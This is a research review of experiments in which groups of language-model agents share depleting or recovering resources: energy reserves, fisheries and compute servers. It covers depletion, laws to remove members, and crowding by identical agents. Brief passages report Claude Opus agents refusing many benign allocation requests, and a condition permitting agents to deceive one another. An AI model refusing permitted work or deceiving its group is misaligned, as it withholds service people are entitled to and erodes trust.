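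The same habit leaves no gap at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, so the Grok agents probably asked for about the same amount at every growth rate. If so, their good results under abundance show that the reserve could meet their needs but are not evidence that they were conserving it.

The GPT groups requested about 6% less than a group that saved nothing, and their reserve lasted longer. The Gemini groups requested about 13.6 kWh a round, more than the 11 kWh they would have been short if they had stored all their surplus. They presumably put some of that surplus into the shared reserve by day and took it back at night. This would explain why they drained the reserve less than the Grok groups did, even though they made the largest requests.

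Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the reserve's decline to repeated heavy requests rather than one late grab. They report average requests for the first twelve rounds, not how requests changed from round to round, so these averages don't show whether the agents cut back as the reserve fell. However, the Grok groups' reserve fell about as fast as it would have under constant requests. It ran out after 14.3 rounds on average, and a group that never saved would have emptied it in round 14.

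After that, the Grok agents seem to have changed their behavior. Agents that still switched nothing off would have needed about 112 kWh from the grid by the end of the run, but the Grok groups bought only 28 kWh on average. Since an empty reserve doesn't regrow, they must have covered most of the difference by switching off demand. They could have done this earlier, but seem to have done it mainly after the reserve was empty. They could also have restarted the reserve by contributing some of their daytime surplus, but on average none of the three models restored it before the end of the run.

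### Impatient, or just not saving?

To find out whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do. Both aim to keep the electricity on at the lowest cost. A kilowatt-hour from the grid costs twice as much as one switched off. Each policy sets fixed fractions of surplus to contribute, demand to switch off and remaining need to request. A planner chooses one policy for all four users to minimize the group's costs. Under open access, each user minimizes only its own costs, given what the others do.

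With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, both benchmarks keep the reserve gap at zero at all four ratios. With a factor of 0.90, the planner still keeps the gap at zero, but open access produces gaps of 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. Open access matches the language-model groups' gaps when its discount factor is about 0.90 for Grok, between 0.90 and 0.91 for Gemini, and between 0.91 and 0.92 for GPT. The researchers therefore say the groups behave like impatient optimisers. This describes the path of the reserve, and the researchers do not claim that the models apply a discount factor internally.

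However, the gaps under open access at 0.90 are almost the same as those of the group that doesn't try to save, apparently because saving isn't worth the trouble for users that impatient. The Grok results therefore fit an agent that considers the future but gives it too little weight just as well as one that never considers the future and requests what it lacks each night.

The agents' choices also left the agents themselves worse off, even within 24 rounds. If a kilowatt-hour from the grid counts as a loss of one and a kilowatt-hour switched off counts as a loss of half, the Grok groups' losses come to roughly 70. A group that kept the reserve near its most productive level would have lost less than 20 and still had a working reserve at the end.

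### Other possible causes

The instructions may have discouraged saving. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running, to limit both its grid purchases and the demand it switched off, and to keep useful charge in its own battery. An agent could protect the reserve mainly by switching off demand or by contributing energy it could have stored, and both conflict with part of those instructions. But the agents were also told to maintain continuity for as long as the run lasted. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either, since self-interested users under open access would have preserved the reserve if they were patient.

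Asking the models to be more public-spirited might have made little difference for some of them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write strategies for three games without communication, including one with a shared resource. They requested half the strategies in selfish terms and half in collective terms. For Gemini and Claude, this wording made much less difference in the shared-resource game than in the other two. But the models wrote complete strategies in advance, which is a different task from choosing a request each night.

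The agents also had little information about how the reserve behaved. The prompt described more inflow when the reserve had room and none when it was full, but omitted that inflow also falls toward zero as the reserve empties. An agent could reasonably conclude that drawing the reserve down would make it refill faster, which is true only when the reserve is more than half full. Each agent saw the expected inflow for the current round and a warning that heavy use reduces capacity, but no record of earlier rounds. It could therefore see that the reserve was low but not that it had been falling for ten rounds.

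Communication might have helped, since GovSim groups overused their resource more when they could not talk, but it is not always necessary. In *Theory of Scene*, a reasoning method let silent GovSim groups last about 85% of the rounds, and 81.5% when agents also could not see one another's past actions. The method prompted agents to work out how to divide the resource, which the energy game's instructions did not do.

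Model size is a less convincing explanation. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small versions of larger models, but Grok-4.3 isn't labeled as one, and its groups had the largest gaps. The older GPT-4o-mini, also a small model, preserved the pool in every equal-power run of Borah's game, again without communication, although that game directly rewarded agents for what they left behind.

More reasoning had mixed effects. At a ratio of 1.2, a high-effort setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. It made no significant difference to GPT, whose gap went from 0.394 to 0.463, or to Grok, whose gap stayed at about 0.58. Gemini's improvement suggests that at least one model was capable of a much better policy than it found at low effort. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate as possible causes, but their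 experiment can't separate them.

### Villagers who have to discover the rules

Gupta and colleagues gave their agents even less information. Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. The agents know from the prompt that each villager needs a fixed amount of fish a day and dies if its payoff becomes negative. They can also see one another's fishing effort and payoffs. The researchers left out how effort turns into fish and how the fish grow back to test whether agents could learn these rules from experience, since models may already know good strategies for games with familiar payoff rules.

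In each round, the villagers choose an effort between 0 and 1 and can punish another villager by reducing its payoff. They then revise their personal strategies, propose a policy for the community and vote on the proposals. The winning policy appears in everyone's prompt in the next round.

The growth rate is 0.2 in the harsh lake and 0.6 in the rich one, so the maximum sustainable yields are 15 and 45 fish a round, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager. The same effort at the same stock brings in the same catch in both lakes, but that catch is three times as large a share of the maximum sustainable yield in the harsh one. The prompts don't mention the growth rate, so the villagers can adjust to it only by watching what happens.

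Each villager also starts with a short personal strategy. An altruistic one might be "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one "Take as much as you can before others do". The researchers compared all-altruistic, all-selfish and evenly mixed groups. They ran each combination of model, lake and starting mix ten times, for up to 50 rounds per run. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first villager starved, so a group could fail by catching either too many fish or too few.

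Gupta and colleagues first tried the game with simple programmed agents instead of language models. In the harsh lake, altruistic groups lasted longest because they preserved the stock. In the rich lake, selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which caught too little to stay alive, and mixed groups did best. The altruists also punished others at a different rate from the selfish agents. The paper's text describes them as punishing more, but its list of settings has them punishing less, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in survival came from restraint in fishing.

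The larger language models followed a similar pattern in the harsh lake, where groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started with altruistic strategies. Groups of smaller models overfished early and collapsed whatever their starting strategies. The effect of the starting strategy appeared to depend on the model (p = 0.012), and there was no clear effect across all the models together.

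In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with 2% for the starting mix of strategies. DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than all the others and often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were too cautious, since their catches settled at a lower level.

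Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved in the rich lake because they caught too little. Measuring only overfishing would have made these groups look responsible. Smaller models often lasted longer when they started with a selfish strategy, which led them to catch enough to live on. However, the effect of the starting strategy did not differ significantly between models in the rich lake (p = 0.45), so this weakness may not be specific to small models.

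The villagers' policies offer some evidence that they learned from experience. In published examples from the rich lake, both the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o groups began by recommending maximum effort. The DeepSeek-R1 group had reduced its target to 0.6 by round 10, and cautiously allowed up to 0.65 from round 40. The GPT-4o group reduced its target to 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20 and 0.6 by round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but they decline slowly in these examples. The examples cover only one growth rate, so they don't show whether groups settled on a lower effort in the harsh lake.

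The shared policy seems to have helped. In further runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, groups that could vote on a policy but not learn from their neighbors' results lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 16.2 for groups that could do neither. This makes it more plausible that the energy users failed partly because they couldn't communicate, since they had no way to agree on a policy.

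### Slow growth and slowing growth

No agent in either experiment experienced a change in the regrowth rate. Slower regrowth must have caused the larger gaps in the energy game's main comparison, since nothing else differed, but the slower reserves regrew slowly from the start.

This distinction may matter less than usual for the energy users. They kept no record of earlier rounds, so they would see a drop in regrowth only as a smaller figure for expected inflow, and could not tell whether that figure had just fallen or had always been low. If the Grok agents asked for the same amount at every growth rate, they would probably keep asking for it after a drop.

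The villagers are harder to predict because they carry strategies and policies from one round to the next. If regrowth slowed in round 20, a group would still have the policy it had developed under faster regrowth. It might notice falling catches and vote for less effort, as the GPT-4o group did over its first 30 rounds, but such an adjustment could easily be too slow. In Rehm's fishery, where the carrying capacity falls during play, runs last at most 12 rounds.

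## What do language-model groups do when a fishery declines or regrows unpredictably?

Most groups of language-model agents failed when their lake's carrying capacity fell during play. When the capacity stayed at 100 units, just over half of Rehm's groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving. Only 5% did so when it fell to 65, and none did when it fell to 56. Letting the agents pass binding laws barely changed the results in the shrinking lakes.

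### Why the group has to save early

The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, starts five agents with a full lake of 100 units and no savings. Each agent needs seven units a round, so the group needs 35 a round, or 420 over 12 rounds. Agents can cover a poor catch only from savings.

In both declines, capacity drops from 100 to 85 and then to 70, before settling at 65 in the milder decline and 56 in the steeper one. A group that takes half the current capacity each round always keeps the lake full. Its catches compare with its needs as follows.

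| Round | Catch, milder decline | Compared with the 35 needed | Catch, steeper decline | Compared with the 35 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +15 | 50 | +15 |
| 2 | 42.5 | +7.5 | 42.5 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 4 to 12, each | 32.5 | −2.5 | 28 | −7 |
| Total | 420 | 0 | 379.5 | −40.5 |

In the milder decline, this group can feed everyone only if it saves all 22.5 spare units from the first two rounds and spends them over the last nine. In the steeper decline, those savings no longer cover the shortfall by round seven. The smaller lake then yields 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents.

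Catching only what the group needs in the first round is a mistake here. If the agents catch 35 units, they leave 65, which would double to 130, but the lake now has room for only 85. They could have caught another 22.5 units and the lake would still have refilled to 85. That extra catch alone would cover every later shortfall in the milder decline. In the steeper decline, even agents that foresaw all of it and ran the lake down at the end would be 11 units short in the last round.

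The published prompts gave agents no forecast of how the lake would change. In all three versions, the instructions for writing laws described a lake that holds 100 tons. Agents saw the lake's current state when they wrote laws, and the laws could refer to its current capacity. An agent could still have noticed the change, because a group that left 65 units in the first round would expect a full lake of 100 and find only 85.

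The decline started immediately and ended by round four. Agents therefore had most of the game to adjust to the smaller lake, but the best time to save had passed before they had much evidence that they needed to. They also had no long stable period in which to form habits, so the experiment doesn't test whether an established group can change its habits.

### How the groups did

Each row below covers 40 runs, five for each of the eight models. A member that the others remove by law does not count as starving.

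| Final capacity | Agents could make laws | Finished with no one starving | Finished with at least one member | Average rounds | Rounds with a catch above half the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 52.5% | 72.5% | 10.0 | 20.8% |
| 100 | Yes | 75.0% | 85.0% | 11.1 | 19.8% |
| 65 | No | 5.0% | 20.0% | 7.4 | 59.8% |
| 65 | Yes | 5.0% | 22.5% | 8.6 | 53.1% |
| 56 | No | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5 | 54.4% |
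| 56 | Yes | 2.5% | 25.0% | 8.1 | 57.7% |

It is uncertain whether laws helped in the constant lake, where 12 matched pairs of runs succeeded only with laws and three only without them (p = 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for the study's six main comparisons). In the milder decline, laws kept groups going about one round longer but did not save more of them from starvation.

What Rehm calls overshoot, shown in the last column of the table, rose from about a fifth of rounds in the constant lake to more than half in the shrinking ones. Much of the rise could have occurred even if the agents' catches had not changed as the lake declined. Five agents that each catch the seven units they need take 35 in total, which is below the limit of 50 in the constant lake but above the limits of 32.5 and 28 in the smaller ones.

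The groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini seem to have kept catching the same amount as the lake declined, neither saving while it was large nor cutting back once it was small. In the constant lake, they caught exactly 35 units a round on average, shared them equally, and all survived. In the milder decline without laws, all five groups collapsed in the eighth round, and their total catch again works out to about 35 units a round. Their overshoot rose from zero to 50% of rounds, though their average catch had hardly changed.

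Judging by the published totals, the average catch without laws across all eight models was about 40 units a round in the constant lake, 36 in the milder decline and 33 in the steeper one. Catches thus fell by roughly 11% and 17%, while the sustainable harvest from a full lake eventually fell by 35% and 44%. Even these reductions may not reflect restraint, because groups catch less in their last rounds, when few fish remain.

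Overshoot also misses some overuse because it compares the catch with the lake's capacity rather than the fish left in it. If 30 units remain in a lake that can hold 65, a group can take all of them without exceeding the limit of 32.5.

Each model had only five runs per lake, but several of the individual results help explain the averages. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups lasted 2.6 rounds in the constant lake and 2.8 in the milder decline, so the shrinking capacity probably didn't cause their early failure. Mistral Large 3 groups, by contrast, reached round 12 in every run of both lakes and rarely exceeded the limit, but on average only 1.6 of the five members survived. The constant lake had enough fish for everyone, so the members who died there starved because of how much the agents caught and how they shared the catch.

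Without laws, Qwen 3.5 Flash was the only model with groups that got through the milder decline without anyone starving, and two of its five groups did so. Its groups exceeded the limit in 59% of rounds on average, almost the same as the figure for all models, so overshoot was a poor predictor of which groups would cope.

### Laws to reduce demand

After each harvest, agents could discuss the situation and propose laws, written as short computer programs. The simulation tested each program on a copy of the current game, showed the voters what it would change, and put it to a majority vote. Laws could limit catches, move savings between members or remove a member from the fishery.

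However, the simulation did not allow a law to set an agent's catch limit so low that the agent would starve. The limits for five agents without savings therefore totaled at least 35 units, more than either shrunken lake could sustain. If the group had not saved in time, a law could reduce demand to a sustainable level only by removing an agent.

Agents often proposed removing members but almost never approved it. Of 2,171 proposals across the three lakes, 16.9% were to remove members named in the test run, and only 1.6% of those passed. Catch limits were the most common kind of proposal, and 35.4% of them passed.

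In the steeper decline, the agents passed only two of the 118 proposed laws that named members to be removed. Removing one agent would have brought demand down to 28 units, which would have been enough in a full lake, but 91 of the proposals would have removed two or more, often including the agent proposing them. Larger removals may have made sense in a lake that the agents had already depleted, but they were harder to pass, and only one of the 91 did. It removed four of its group's five members, three of whom voted for it, and that group was the only one of the 40 in which nobody starved.

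Agents voted for a law that would remove them only 6% of the time, so self-interest explains part of the resistance. But agents who would have stayed voted for it only 18% of the time, so most were also unwilling to remove others.

Early removals seemed to work better. Nobody starved in any of the seven runs where the first removal came within the first three rounds. When the first removal came in the seventh round or later, one group in six avoided starvation. Rehm cautions that groups healthy enough to pass laws early might have survived anyway.

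In a separate test, agents with no history in the game voted on a law to remove one member. The ballot stated the lake's future capacity and whether it could feed everyone. Approval was 50 percentage points higher when the lake could not feed all five than when it could. Agents can therefore take scarcity into account when it is stated explicitly. In the game, they had to recognise the decline, work out how many members the lake could support, and agree on a law before the fish ran out.

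### More reasoning and a starting reserve

Rehm also tested changes to the set-up in the steeper decline. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Overshoot fell from 57.7% to 35% of rounds, and the agents passed 62% of their proposals, up from 23.6%.

All 11 successful groups had removed at least one member. Extended reasoning seems to have helped agents accept a smaller group rather than find a way to keep everyone. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each went from no successes to three in five runs, but Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted an average of 2.8 rounds, down from 10.4.

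A shared starting reserve of 100 units also raised the success rate to 27.5%. The reserve was more than twice the 40.5-unit shortfall that a group would face if it kept the lake full, so no one had to leave. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Overshoot stayed at 57.3%, so the groups survived on stored wealth without overfishing any less.

The other 29 groups failed even though the reserve was large enough. Agents had to pass a law before they could use any of it, and the five GPT-5.4 Nano groups never produced a valid one. All five collapsed, after 3.4 rounds on average.

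Reasoning and the reserve both produced large improvements (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002, respectively, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote had a less certain effect. It raised the success rate to 15% (p = 0.062), although that agent could remove members at will.

### Regrowth that changes every round

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, kept the lake's capacity constant at 100 tons of fish but made growth unpredictable. Each month in their simulation, AgentElect, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, with all values equally likely and an average of 2. The agents know the range but choose their catches before the draw.

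Taking 50 tons from a full 100-ton lake gives an expected stock of only 87.5 tons the next month, even though average growth would double the remaining 50 tons to 100. The lake can't hold more than 100 tons, so above-average growth can't make up for below-average growth. Half the time, the growth factor is below 2 and averages 1.5, which gives an average stock of 75 tons. The other half of the time, the stock stops at 100 tons, so the overall average is 87.5.

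More generally, if a group leaves X tons, and X is at least a third of the lake's capacity, the expected stock the next month is

150 − X/4 − 2,500/X.

This equals 100 only if X is 100, so a group that insisted on keeping the lake full on average could never fish. A more useful target is the stock that gives the largest average catch. If the group leaves X tons every month, its expected catch is the formula minus X. This is greatest when X is about 45 tons, which gives about 38 tons a month. With a growth factor of exactly 2 every month, the group could catch 50.

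Taking 50 tons from a full lake is therefore close to the best first move, but repeating that catch after poor growth is dangerous. If the growth factor is 1.2, the lake starts the second month with 60 tons. Another catch of 50 would leave only 10, which could grow to 30 at most. A group following Reed's constant-escapement rule, with a target of leaving 45 tons, would catch 15 instead.

### Elected leaders

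Faulkner and colleagues designed AgentElect to test leadership, and random growth in the fish stock is part of the background. In the standard version, eight agents fish for up to six months. Four are candidates for leader, and their instructions give them personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each month, the candidates write plans for managing the lake and the other four agents vote. Everyone sees the winning plan before fishing, but no one has to follow it. Only the leader sees the true catches, and after the harvest the leader reports on them and opens a discussion.

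The researchers compared these groups with groups that had one permanent leader or none. They report that elected leaders increased the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% over groups with no leader. A plain average of their published results gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. The effect also differed greatly between models, as these results show for eight agents instructed to be honest.

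| Model | Leader | Average months survived, out of six | Runs that lasted six months | Average total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 tons |
| GPT-4o | Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 tons |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 3.5 | 30% | 153 tons |
| GPT-4.1 | Elected | 5.4 | 80% | 178 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.9 | 90% | 114 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Elected | 5.7 | 93% | 213 tons |

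A group that emptied the lake in the first month would catch 100 tons, while one that always left about 45 tons in the lake would average 246 tons over six months. The GPT-4o groups without a leader usually did little better than emptying the lake at once. The Gemini groups without a leader kept fish in their lake but caught only about 19 tons a month, half of what it could support. GPT groups with elected leaders survived longer than those without. Gemini groups with elected leaders fished more heavily, which was an improvement because the leaderless groups had caught too little.

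Electing leaders did not help in every condition. When the instructions allowed agents to deceive one another, GPT-4.1 groups of eight lasted 3.3 months with elected leaders and 3.4 months without a leader.

Elections may also matter less than having a sensible plan. Groups without a leader had no plan to read and no candidates with assigned personalities, so the vote was not the only difference between them and the other groups. GPT-4o groups with a permanent leader whose instructions favored both its own and the group's welfare lasted 5.8 months and caught 221 tons, more than the groups with elections. Groups with a permanent competitive leader lasted 1.1 months. Voters generally preferred the more cooperative candidates, which would explain much of the benefit of elections.

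### Did catches follow the draws?

Groups that always catch very little can survive bad draws without responding to them, and the Gemini groups without leaders might have done this. Testing for a response would require comparing catches after good and bad draws. Faulkner and colleagues report average catches for each type of leader but not this comparison.

Published examples suggest that some groups planned to adjust their limits but often kept them the same. In one group with a permanent cooperative leader, the agents agreed to a limit of five tons each and renewed it for several months. They also set up a committee to monitor growth and recommend changes. By the start of the sixth month, the lake was down to 76 tons of fish, and the limit was still five tons each.

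That limit allows eight agents to take 40 tons a month, slightly more than the 38 the lake can supply on average over the long run. Starting from a full lake, the agents could easily fish at that rate for six months, but not indefinitely. When the lake held 76 tons, leaving 45 would have meant cutting the limit to just under four tons each.

Even a small catch per agent can be too large. In another example, one leader reported that eight agents took two tons each from a lake holding 21 tons of fish, which left five. The randomly drawn growth factor was a low 1.43, so the stock recovered to only about seven tons.

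## Do agents take more when a resource recovers?

In the closest test so far, language-model agents mostly left a recovered resource unused unless they knew it could recover or saw evidence that it had. Once they knew, many started using it at the same time and left other capacity idle. However, the resource was computing capacity rather than a stock of fish or apples.

### The cost of taking too little

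Taking too little is a common failure in real fisheries. Hilborn, Hively and colleagues (2021), in *Global status of groundfish stocks*, reviewed 349 stocks of cod, flatfish, rockfish and similar species, which supply about 90% of the world's groundfish catch. They estimated that the fishing levels of the time would produce 76% of the possible yield. Light fishing of healthy stocks accounted for 67% of the missing yield, and excessive fishing for only 15%. The other 18% came from overfished stocks that were rebuilding, where a low catch may well be sensible. Hilborn and colleagues add that there may be other reasons not to fish a healthy stock fully.

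Underuse can be fatal to agents that live off the resource, as it was for some altruistic villagers in Gupta and colleagues' rich lake.

When growth recovers, the right response can be to take more immediately. Suppose a lake is full at 100 tons of fish, the group takes 33 tons a month, and the fish left multiply by 1.5, which refills the lake. If the factor returns to 2, the group can take 50 tons a month, because the remaining 50 will double to 100. If it keeps taking 33, the remaining 67 tons will also grow only to 100, the most the lake can hold, so the group gains nothing by taking less.

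When a resource's capacity recovers, a group first has to reduce its catch to benefit. Suppose a lake's capacity has fallen to 65 tons, the group takes 32.5 tons a month, and the capacity then returns to 100. If the group keeps taking 32.5 tons, the 32.5 left in the water double to 65 each month, and the stock never grows beyond that. If it takes only 15 tons for one month, the remaining 50 double to 100, and it can then take 50 every month. It makes up the lost catch by the end of the second month, but in the first month an observer might think the group had missed the recovery.

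### No clear test with a recovering stock

No published experiment appears to have given AI agents a stock whose regrowth or capacity rises permanently during a run. In Rehm's fishery, the capacity stays constant or falls. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, growth can be faster one month than the last, but one month's growth rate doesn't affect the next. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues slowed regrowth in their orchard only temporarily, so it must have sped up again, but they report results for whole episodes and not separately for the period after it did.

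Two other studies come close to testing this. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents live through 25 cycles of summer and winter per episode. Supply rises repeatedly, but on a regular schedule, and the study is about how farming begins. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) compares how readily evolved agents eat a resource in view when resources are scarce and when they are plentiful. Some agents behaved much the same in both settings, and others were greedier under scarcity. Since scarcity and plenty were tested separately, the results don't show what an agent does when scarcity ends.

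### A server that recovers before its report does

In the server experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, 16 agents each had four rounds to get one job processed. The small server had room for two jobs in every round, and the large one had room for six in the last two rounds only. In each round, an agent could choose a server or wait. If too many agents chose the same server, a lottery decided which jobs were processed, and the losers could try again in the next round.

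The status report was two rounds late, so it listed the large server's capacity as six while the server was down and as zero once it was working again. A group that used every available place could still finish all 16 jobs.

This server capacity renews each round whatever the agents do, so a wrong guess does less harm than in a fishery. An unused place on a server is lost when the round ends, whereas an uncaught fish may still breed. The experiment can show whether agents discover and use new capacity, but not whether they can increase a harvest without overshooting.

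### Discovering the recovery

The first tests used two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Software made the choices in the first two rounds, sending every job to the small server, so that all groups had the same history. Twelve agents then chose freely in the third round, when the large server had just recovered.

Some agents received a 69-word description of how the large server might start with no capacity, could return to six once, and would then stay there. The description did not include the time of the recovery or an instruction to look for it. Other agents received only the basic instructions, or those plus a reminder of similar length that the report might be out of date.

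Without the description, agents chose the large server in none of 1,152 decisions. With it, the result depended on the layout of the report. When the report was compact, 0.7% of Luna agents and 1.4% of Haiku agents tried the large server. When an expanded report gave a separate observation time for each server and labelled the figures as delayed, 58.3% of Luna agents and 99.3% of Haiku agents did. In a follow-up, adding only the separate times to the compact report raised the share that tried the large server by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. The agents apparently needed both to know that a zero could turn into a six and to connect this with how old the reported zero was.

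Their reluctance to switch is hard to justify as caution. Twelve agents were competing for two places at the small server, so each had a one-in-six chance of getting one. An agent that switched alone would have been certain of a place if the large server had recovered. Switching was therefore worthwhile for that round if an agent thought the chance of recovery was above one in six, and even the basic instructions mentioned that capacity could change.

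The description also helped when agents chose freely from the start. With the compact report and a count of the previous round's requests, Luna groups missed 60.9% of their deadlines under the basic instructions. They would have missed only 50% if they had always sent every job to the small server. The reminder lowered their missed-deadline rate to 51.6%, and the description lowered it to 6.8%.

Agents could learn of the recovery from the request counts, which showed a success at the large server one round later, while the status report still showed zero. Haiku groups with the basic instructions and the expanded report missed 19.8% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they could not. But the counts could help only after some agent had tried the large server.

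### Acting on one success

Ezaki and colleagues next used software to make the discovery for the agents. After the same first two rounds, the software sent one agent to the large server and 11 to the small one. Three jobs went through, leaving nine agents with one round to go. Half the groups then saw a record of the success at the large server.

Among agents that also had the recovery description, the record raised the share that chose the large server by an average of 68.5 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34.1% to 14.1% for Luna and from 29.7% to 18.8% for Haiku. The lowest possible rate was 6.25%, because one of the nine remaining jobs had to fail.

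Groups could use a discovery that they would not have made on their own. Haiku agents with only the reminder never tried the large server until they saw the record, and then all of them chose it. The wording still mattered. Under the basic instructions and the compact report, only 0.9% of Haiku agents chose the large server even after seeing the record.

### Why identical agents crowd together

Two more jobs could have gone through. In all 24 Haiku groups that had both the description and the record, the nine remaining agents all chose the large server. It processed six jobs, and the small server stood idle. If m agents choose the large server and b choose the small one, the group completes

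min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs, so seven agents at one and two at the other would have finished eight.

Selfishness doesn't explain this, because an agent that joined eight rivals at the large server had a two-in-three chance of success, while one that chose the small server was certain to succeed.

The agents crowded together because they were copies of one model and had received the same text. None could see what the others were choosing, so they were not following one another. Each copy chose independently but with the same probabilities, so when the text makes one answer almost certain, nearly every copy gives it. A group whose agents each chose the large server about 74% of the time would do best, completing 7.40 of the eight jobs on average. Even then, it would complete all eight only a little more than half the time.

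*Theory of Scene* gives a general limit. If N agents choose independently from K options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

When two agents choose independently among eight targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different targets is at most 7/8. To take all eight targets in four steps, they have to avoid a collision at every step, and the chance of that is at most 27%. A different model or more randomness can't raise these limits as long as the agents share the same probabilities.

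The same habit can be useful when agents need to agree. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), independent copies of 13 models played one-round games without communicating. Pairs of copies often did well when both gained from making the same choice. When they had to choose differently, several of the smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better, so copies of some models can choose differently when they need to, at least in pairs.

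Telling agents about their rivals does not reliably reduce crowding. Haiku agents behaved no differently when told that nine of them were competing. The same information made Luna agents crowd more with the compact report and less with the expanded one.

A warning about crowding can cause crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT-5.4-mini agents chose between two roads each day. When they were all told which road had been less crowded the day before, they split fairly evenly. When they were also warned that many others might take that road, about 96% ended up taking the other one. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes and stayed there for 100 rounds, though an agent could typically have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched roads. Groups of people given the same information and warning stayed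 close to an even split.

A fishery may suffer less from this problem. Five fishers at a full lake can each safely take ten tons, whereas with the servers, different agents must do different things. But fishers that all respond the same way to a recovery could still overshoot. Suppose a lake recovers from 60 tons to 100, which raises the safe total catch by 20 tons, from 30 to 50. If each of the five adds all 20 tons to its old catch of six, they will try to take 130 tons, more than the lake holds.

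### Giving each agent a different number

If identical text causes the crowding, a small difference in the text might reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by giving each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without explaining what it was for. They ran the final round with five models and 24 groups per condition. All agents received the recovery description and the expanded report.

| Model | Jobs completed without the success record | With the record | With the record and a different number for each agent | Choices of the large server with the record only |
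|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 | 215 of 216 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 216 of 216 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 | 212 of 216 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 | 69 of 216 |

Four of the models sent nearly every job to the large server after seeing the record. In the other four cases, Opus refused to answer, which counted as waiting. Gemini agents instead sent 147 of 216 jobs to the small server, which had room for only two per group. Ezaki and colleagues could not explain why.

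The record clearly helped only Sol in this test. Many Luna and Haiku agents had already chosen the large server without it, so their groups were using both servers to some extent. How often they did this varied between test dates even with identical text, from 27% to 52% of Luna's choices, so it is uncertain whether sharing a success helps these two models. The crowding afterwards was much more consistent.

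Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini, but almost all Luna and Haiku agents kept choosing the large server. Opus refused 72 of the 216 requests that included a number, so its result is hard to interpret.

To test whether the numbers had to differ, some groups received one number for all nine agents and others received nine different numbers, drawn from the same set of 24. Sol groups completed 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different ones, and Gemini groups completed 5.50 and 7.25. Each model chose the large server about equally often in both conditions, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. In an earlier test, Sol had chosen the small server only when its number was above 0.7, so with a common number a whole group could switch at once.

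Haiku agents needed an explicit rule for choosing a server. When agents were told to use the small server if they drew a number below 0.22 and the large one otherwise, both Haiku and Sol agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents who drew below 0.22 varied by chance.

Crowding did no harm when the large server could handle the demand. Luna and Haiku groups that saw an accurate record of the recovery completed every job when only six jobs were left, or when they had one more round to finish nine. But when the large server recovered to a capacity of three instead of six, Luna groups completed fewer jobs with the record (3.75) than without it (4.71).

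## How do people respond to scarcity caused by nature or by other users?

People seem to adjust their harvests more when they believe that nature made a resource scarce or plentiful than when they believe their own group did. Rutte, Wilke and Messick (1987), in *Scarcity or abundance caused by people or the environment*, tested this with 72 people. Half found little left in a shared resource, and half found plenty. Within each half, some participants believed that members of their own group were responsible, and an equal number believed that the environment was.

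People generally took more when the resource was plentiful than when it was scarce, but the difference was larger when they thought the environment was responsible for the resource level than when they thought their own group was. People may have held back less when their group had caused a shortage, taken less when their group had left plenty, or both.

The cause of scarcity can matter even to someone who cares only about the size of future harvests. Rivals who have run down a stock will probably do it again and may take whatever that person leaves, whereas a drought is no evidence of how rivals will behave. But this reasoning applies only when there are later harvests. Participants in this experiment harvested only once, so fairness or resentment may have mattered more.

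### Scarce from the start, or made scarce by the group

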